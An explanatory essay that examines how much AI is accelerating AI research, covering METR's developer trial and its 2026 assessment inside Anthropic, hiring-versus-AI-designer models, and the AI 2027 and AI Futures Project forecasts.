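METR ran the best-known controlled trial of AI's effect on developers' speed in 2025. Experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4.

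The slowdown is out of date, because the developers used models from early 2025, and inexperience with the tools explains some of their misjudgement. The trial is still the clearest evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all. There is no reason to think that the error is the same for different people using very different models, but if it were, dividing the recent figure of 12 by 1.4 to correct for it would leave more than 8.

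METR could not run a proper later trial to settle how much has changed since then because, Kwa explains, by 2026 developers so strongly preferred working with AI. Participants must do some of their tasks without AI, and the people who gain most from it are the least willing to do that. They may decline to take part, or take part but withhold the tasks on which AI helps most.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's work 5 times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast. If the developer submits only the second kind of task to the trial, the trial measures a speedup of 1.2 times, while the speedup over the whole job is 1.9 times. METR used surveys instead, in which engineers and researchers estimated their own uplift at around 2.

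Even a perfect trial would measure only how quickly people finish tasks, so finding out whether the models improve faster as a result requires measuring the models too.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR checked estimates against measurements inside Anthropic in 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

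METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as its main measure. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. That range is the team's judgement, not a statistical interval, although thezvi labels it as one in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

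The estimate also depends on the method used to analyse the scores. Reasonable alternative methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The evidence for an acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

METR had not expected to find a much faster pace of research. Research has diminishing returns and relies on growing computing power, so such a pace would normally require a remarkable increase in some other input. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed things up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. He also argued that fully automated research would go at least 10 times as fast, so his low forecast for 2026 did not come from a general belief that extra labour is useless.

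### Whether the pace really doubled

Outsiders can't check the result, which is its most obvious weakness. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR also acknowledges that much of this material has several plausible interpretations and that its own team disagreed about them.

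Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other labs how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

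His reason for secrecy is serious, but it leaves readers relying on a small team's judgement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A company in that position has reasons to appear fast to investors and cautious to regulators, so it is hard to know which way its choices would bias the public evidence.

In August, at least, the company's public wording erred on the low side. Its public risk report stated that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought a true figure above 2 was plausible, but considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told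 readers more.

METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

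Another objection is that AECI covers work that a program or a language model can grade, and training is most effective on that kind of work. Models' progress could therefore have doubled in speed on tests but sped up much less on messy problems. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR raises this possibility itself. METR responds partly by limiting its claim to well-specified tasks. It also notes that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects, in which case the index would understate the acceleration.

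The objection seems strong if the question is how useful the new models are in general. It matters less for the research speed-up, which also counts narrow progress, but outsiders will find it difficult to tell narrow progress from general progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of their 20 November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

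The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's early scores were too low, part of the later rise would be the company catching up with its true level. METR considers this as one explanation for why the ratio drops to 1.4 when it adds other developers' models. The other is that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. The true ratio would be 1.4 instead of 1.9 if Anthropic's old pace had been about 36% faster than its scores suggest. That error would be large but possible, since Anthropic released few models in those years.

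A single unusually good model could also make the pace look faster, because a line drawn through that year would be steeper even if progress then returned to its old rate. thezvi accepts that the public models alone would fit this explanation, with the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but argues that the internal models rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Three of those models finished training between July and October 2026, so the best evidence that the faster pace has lasted comes from systems that outsiders can't test.

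### How much of the change comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

METR is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. That power was also growing during the comparison period, so the old pace already includes the effect of that growth, and only faster growth than before could explain an acceleration.

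This doesn't rule out every effect of spending on chips, since a company can also use more of them for experiments or for running agents. Under Greenblatt's formula, if a lab's experiment compute grew fourfold in a year instead of the usual threefold, its research would be about 14% faster by the end of the year than on the old trend. To produce the full 1.9 without any help from AI, the lab would need about four times the experiment compute that the old trend would have supplied. Extra chips could therefore explain some of the change, but it would take a very large number of them to explain most of it.

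The timing fits a growing role for AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution, but the rise matches METR's view that AI contributed less in late 2025 than a year later.

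The index does not convert directly into a speed-up. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35. But people also use Claude for the other 74%, and Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates the trend to Claude leading a company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. This forecast seems weak because a rise from 1% to 26% is little evidence of how hard the last tenth will be to automate.

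The staff's estimate of 12 fits the measured pace less well. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 12 would make the lab's research 3.9 times as fast, about twice the 1.9 that METR found. Part of the difference arises because the 12 describes users of the best model at the end of the year, while the 1.9 is an average for the whole company since the previous October.

The measured pace also includes gains from growing computing power. If those gains made up half of the old progress and continued at their usual rate, better methods must have arrived 2.8 times as fast as before. That speed-up would require an uplift of about 6.5, so the staff's figure would be too high by a factor of about two, instead of almost four.

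METR also looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration. It found no sign that algorithms, computing power for training or experiments, or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible limits changed several times as it got more information, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public report.

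This is some evidence against the strongest sceptical claim, that AI labour is already useless without more chips. We can't use it to estimate how much labour a lab could add before chips became the main limit, because σ has little effect on the speed-up from small increases in labour. In the earlier formula with equal weights, tripling research labour gives a speed-up of 1.5 if σ is 0.5 and 1.9 if σ is 2. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish between these.

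### What extra hiring would have done

Anthropic's acceleration came from people working with AI assistants. McCandlish summarizes the findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The result therefore doesn't measure how much a superhuman AI designer would speed up research. It also doesn't measure the effect of additional human researchers, because nobody ran the same company for a year with more staff and no AI.

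Headcount growth is a rough substitute. Staff at the leading labs usually grows two- to threefold a year, and the old pace of progress already includes the effect of that growth, so hiring at the same rate would not have sped up progress beyond that pace.

If Anthropic's research staff had tripled in a year when it would normally have doubled, the company would have ended the year with 1.5 times as many researchers as on its old trend. With the parallelization exponent λ between 0.4 and 0.7, they would have supplied between 1.2 and 1.3 times as much research labour, and scarce chips would have reduced the effect on progress. A hiring surge of this size could explain a good part, but far from all, of the acceleration that METR attributes to causes other than AI.

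The table shows how many people it would have taken to match what AI did, based on METR's guess that AI raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the old one. To produce that increase, research has to go 1.7 times as fast if all progress comes from research, or 2.4 times as fast if half comes from growing computing power.

| Research speed-up to match | Role of chips | Staff needed if λ = 0.7 | Staff needed if λ = 0.4 |
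|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | No limit | 2.2 times | 3.9 times |
| 1.7 | As important as labour (σ = 1) | 4.7 times | 15 times |
| 2.4 | No limit | 3.6 times | 9 times |
| 2.4 | As important as labour (σ = 1) | 13 times | 87 times |

The top left of the table assumes that people divide the work well and that chips hardly matter. In that case, a lab could have matched the AI with about one extra year of ordinary hiring, so a sceptic could accept METR's whole report and still hold that AI has so far helped no more than a bigger staff would have. But a sceptic whose argument relies on a shortage of chips can't also assume that chips hardly matter.

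If chips matter as much as labour, hiring looks much less practical. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees at the end of 2025, according to Shibu, and not all of them were researchers. Even in the second row, the company would have needed 14,000 to 45,000 people if its other departments had grown in proportion, and would have had to find and train them within a year.

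## Combining the factors into an estimate

The example lab can either expand to 10,000 human researchers or run 10,000 AI designers at ten times human speed. The speed-up from each option depends mainly on the parallelization exponent λ, on how easily research labour can replace experiment compute (σ), and on how well the designers choose experiments. The table shows speed-ups relative to the lab's present pace for three illustrative combinations of values for these factors.

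| Estimate | λ | σ | How well designers choose experiments | Added humans | AI designers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.5 | As well as today's staff | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.8 | Twice as well | 1.5 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| High | 0.7 | 1 | Four times as well | 2.2 | 14 | 6.3 |

The ratio is the lab's speed with the designers divided by its speed with the same number of hired people, calculated from unrounded speed-ups.

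The low estimate assumes, as a sceptic would, that chips are so scarce that no amount of labour could more than double the lab's pace, and that the AI designers are fast but no better at research than the staff. The middle estimate adds a judgement factor of 2, the bottom of the range of 2 to 3 that tests of current models support. The high estimate requires judgement well beyond any measured so far. The true speed-up could be below the low estimate or above the high one, since Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ alone ran from about zero to 2.58.

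For the middle row, ρ = (0.8 − 1)/0.8 = −0.25, so 1/ρ = −4. The hired staff supply L = 10^0.4 = 2.51 times today's labour, and experiment compute, K, stays at 1. L^ρ is then 2.51^−0.25 = 0.794 and K^ρ is 1, so their average is 0.897, and 0.897^−4 = 1.54. The designers supply L = 25.1, and they choose experiments twice as well, which makes K = 2. L^ρ is then 0.447 and K^ρ is 0.841, so their average is 0.644, and 0.644^−4 = 5.8. The designers' result is 5.8/1.54 = 3.8 times the hired staff's.

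Even if the ratio is low, a lab couldn't easily match the designers' pace by hiring more people. By the same formula, that would take about 3.2 million people in the low estimate, 260 million in the middle one and 1.9 million in the high one. The middle figure is the largest because the extra people have to make up for the designers' better judgement while λ is only 0.4.

### Which assumption matters most

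Each row below changes one assumption in the middle estimate and keeps the others.

| Change | Added humans | AI designers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Designers choose experiments no better than today's staff | 1.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Designers choose four times as well | 1.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| Designers work 3 times as fast as people | 1.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Designers work 30 times as fast | 1.5 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
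| σ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| σ = 1 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| λ = 0.7 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Compute has three-quarters of the weight | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Compute has a quarter of the weight | 2.0 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| Designers occupy a fifth of the experiment chips | 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Of these factors, judgement affects the ratio most. Doubling it again, from two to four times as good, raises the ratio by 55%, while doubling the designers' speed raises it by about 25%, because experiments already limit the lab more than labour does. Even if σ were 0, so that extra labour added nothing, designers who chose experiments twice as well would double the lab's pace.

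λ hardly affects the ratio. If work divides more easily among many workers, the hired staff benefit too, and the ratio even falls slightly. So the dispute over how well a million copies could work together matters a great deal for forecasts of the total speed-up, but much less for the comparison with hiring the same number of people.

The weight on compute affects the estimate nearly as much as judgement does, and there is little evidence for its value. OpenAI's survey of its research staff suggested a weight between 0.36 and 0.5. A weight of 0.36 would raise the middle ratio to 4.7.

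The ratio stays well above 2 if only chips are scarce, or if only the designers' judgement is ordinary. A sceptic has to assume both to get it down to 1.3. If the designers also use a fifth of the chips meant for experiments, that ratio falls to 1.1, and the lab would gain almost nothing by choosing them over people, except perhaps lower costs.

### Whether the ratio then widens

These ratios apply to the lab's first months. After that, better software increases the designers' research effort but not the staff's. How the ratio then changes depends on the returns parameter r multiplied by the pass-through p.

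The hired staff's total effort grows in proportion to time, t. If r × p is below 1, the designers' total effort grows roughly as t^(1/(1 − r × p)), so the ratio of the designers' pace to the staff's on the same date approaches 1/(1 − r × p). If r × p is 1 or more, the ratio grows without limit.

In the high estimate, labour and compute count equally, so extra labour has a pass-through of 0.5. With r at 1.39, the ratio would fall from 6.3 towards 3.3. The lab with the designers would still pull ahead, but more slowly than at first. The ratio would rise only if r were above about 1.7.

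The result changes if better software also increases what the designers learn from each experiment in the same proportion. The pass-through is then 1, and the ratio widens without limit at r = 1.39 but approaches 3.3 at r = 0.7. In the low estimate, extra labour adds so little that no plausible r would widen the ratio.

### How AI 2027 arrived at 5, 25 and 250

The scenario *AI 2027* contains much larger speed-ups. Its companion *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how much faster algorithmic progress would run with AI than with humans only. A "superhuman coder", which does all of a company's coding at least as well as its best coder, gives a multiplier of 5. A "superhuman AI researcher", which does the whole job of the best human researcher, gives 25, and a "superintelligent" one gives 250. In each case the company can run 30 AI workers for every human researcher, and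 each AI worker finishes its tasks 30 times as fast.

For the coder, they assumed that coding would take about a hundredth of the time, and then considered how a lab would use its chips differently. Concentrating the chips on the most valuable project gives a factor of 1.5 to 3, because they would no longer sit idle while people wrote code. Running smaller experiments gives 1.2 to 2, wasting less compute another 1.2 to 2, and testing more in each experiment 1.1 to 1.5. They took off up to 20% because copies of the coder may share blind spots. The product is about 5.8, and they settled on 5.

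The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland considered too high. They preferred an estimate built from polls. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was that with a tenth of their compute, they would work at about 60% of their present pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier AI research, which uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time, so progress goes 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then roughly halved the result because the copies are alike, which gave 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

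Their other method started from Forethought's interviews with AI researchers, whose answers averaged about 5. They doubled this because half of ordinary progress comes from chips, multiplied the result by the same 2.5 for ability, and got about 24.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is not very reassuring, because both results use the same factor of 2.5 and only the first is reduced to account for copies being alike. The interviewees had imagined copies of all their different colleagues, so the second result should be reduced for this too, to about 12.

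The figure of 250 depends on the same survey as the factor of 2.5. The eight respondents were friends of the forecasters and current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. For research judgement alone, their median estimate of the step from median researchers to the best was a factor of 3.25. The superintelligent researcher is defined as two such steps above the best human, which gives a factor of about 10 (3.25 squared). If each of those two steps were a factor of only 2, the overall multiplier would be 100 instead of 250.

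Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the best human researcher's judgement is probably not near the limit, because judgement varies widely even among top researchers, with no sign of levelling off. This is a fair reason to expect that a superhuman AI's judgement could be better, but it is little evidence of how much better. They have since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

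The same steps apply to the example lab. Ten times the speed, with a tenth of the compute per hour of thought, gives a factor of 10 × 0.4 = 4. If 30 times as many workers give a factor of 3, ten times as many give about 2.1. Multiplying these two factors together, then by 2.5 for ability, and halving the result for similarity gives the designers a speed-up of about 10. Hired staff reach 2.1, so the ratio is about 5, between the middle and high estimates. AI 2027's figure of 25 is much larger mainly because it assumes a bigger, faster workforce and compares it with a human staff that has not grown thirtyfold.

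The scenario's explosive pace also requires these multipliers to rise quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that humans alone would need 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one (80% interval 2.3 to 380), and that AI would cut this to about four months. Their central case implies an r of about 4, far above the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for subfields of AI. They defend the high value by arguing that new methods bring capabilities the old ones could never reach, which measuring only compute savings misses.

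### A pilot study of expert forecasts

Other forecasters have been much more cautious. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting it, and ten "superforecasters", who have exceptional records on general forecasting questions. Both groups estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

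Meeting this threshold would probably require methods to improve more than three times as fast, because it also counts progress from chips, and both groups thought the supply of chips was unlikely to accelerate much. If half of ordinary progress comes from chips and their supply grows at the usual rate, methods have to improve five times as fast for overall progress to triple. The designers in the middle estimate would only just achieve that, and the hired staff would fall far short.

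The forecasts therefore combine doubt about whether such designers will exist in time and how much they would help. Conditional forecasts partly separate the two. When forecasters were asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Both groups still thought a tripling unlikely, which is closer to the low estimate than to the others. When asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, however, the expert forecasters thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

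Eighteen people are too few to support firm conclusions, and METR presents the results only as suggestive. Some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and only five of the eight experts had a degree in a relevant field or research experience in machine learning.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, has repeatedly revised its forecasts, largely because it changed its estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because it assumed smaller speed-ups before then. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

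Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). One reason was that AI systems were completing longer coding tasks sooner than the group had expected. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They track the speedup factor minus 1, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling of AI's contribution.

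The largest revision followed METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. By this measure, progress was now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the forecasters who wrote the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

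They checked this date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending staff reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. These methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is not strong confirmation. The update is mainly about when such a researcher will arrive and gives little new reason to change the ratios for the example lab.

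Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 1.7 figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and some of the acceleration would come from those chips. He puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, while METR had guessed 80%. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute had both grown 1.9-fold beyond their old trends, progress would be 1.9 times as fast, but labour alone would have made it only 1.4 times as fast. The argument deserves weight, but how much depends on how far Anthropic expanded its research compute.

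Others disagree about what happens next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) observes that if the acceleration compounds, which roughly requires r × p to be above 1, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that results from real work inside OpenAI and Google contradict the forecasts. The length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 had projected. OpenAI reports faster growth at lower reliability, with its agents' estimated success on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rising from 13% in March to 35% in October. Both results are compatible with a 1.7-fold speed-up, since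 assistants can help a lot without being reliable enough to work alone. But they are a good reason to doubt that the same trend will lead directly to an AI that can replace the researchers.

### Common errors

Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from a few mistakes that are easy to check for. One is to multiply the number of copies by their pace and call the product a speed-up. Thirty copies at 30 times human speed then become a factor of 900, although Kokotajlo and Lifland's own steps for speed and number come to only 7 × 3 = 21.

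Mistaking researcher uplift for company speed-up is harder to spot, because both may be reported as "AI makes us several times faster". The sign of this mistake is that the figure comes from asking individuals about their own work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), METR regarded the staff reports of a twelvefold gain as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort. Confusing the two can also lead to underestimates. Lifland and colleagues warn that for a company to progress 1.7 times as fast, its employees would have to be much more than 1.7 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, that speed-up requires an uplift of about 2.6.

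A forecaster can also count the same limit twice. AI 2027's estimate of a 25-fold speedup in progress already accounts for the shortage of chips, which is why it counts a 30-fold increase in speed as a factor of 7. Someone who treats the 25 as a gain in labour and applies Greenblatt's formula to it gets 5.9, which deducts for the shortage a second time. A forecaster can avoid this by checking whether the starting figure measures labour or progress.

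Counting a gain twice makes the estimate too high. *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of AI 2027, illustrates how four gains could multiply to a 2,500-fold speed-up: choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half the experiments, and using a twenty-fifth of the compute. Each would be a remarkable achievement. They may also overlap, since choosing a better experiment often means finding a smaller one that answers the same question.

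Comparing AI designers with a lab that does no hiring overstates their advantage over additional human researchers. In the middle estimate, the designers make the lab 5.8 times as fast as it is today, but only 3.8 times as fast as it would be with the larger staff. When a speedup is given "compared with no AI", the baseline therefore needs checking. Kokotajlo and Lifland's baseline includes human staff growing at the historical rate, so it allows for ordinary hiring but not for a sudden tenfold expansion.

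Finally, faster algorithmic progress speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor when some of that progress comes from additional chips. The example lab has a fixed supply of chips, so all its progress comes from better methods. In a company where chips normally supply half of the progress and keep arriving at the usual rate, the middle estimate would make overall progress 3.4 times as fast with the designers and 1.3 times as fast with hired staff, lowering the ratio to 2.7. Confusing algorithmic progress with overall progress can also lead people to misread a company's safety rules. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is a doubling of the pace of overall progress. If chips supplied half of that progress, doubling the pace of better methods alone would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, which is below the threshold.
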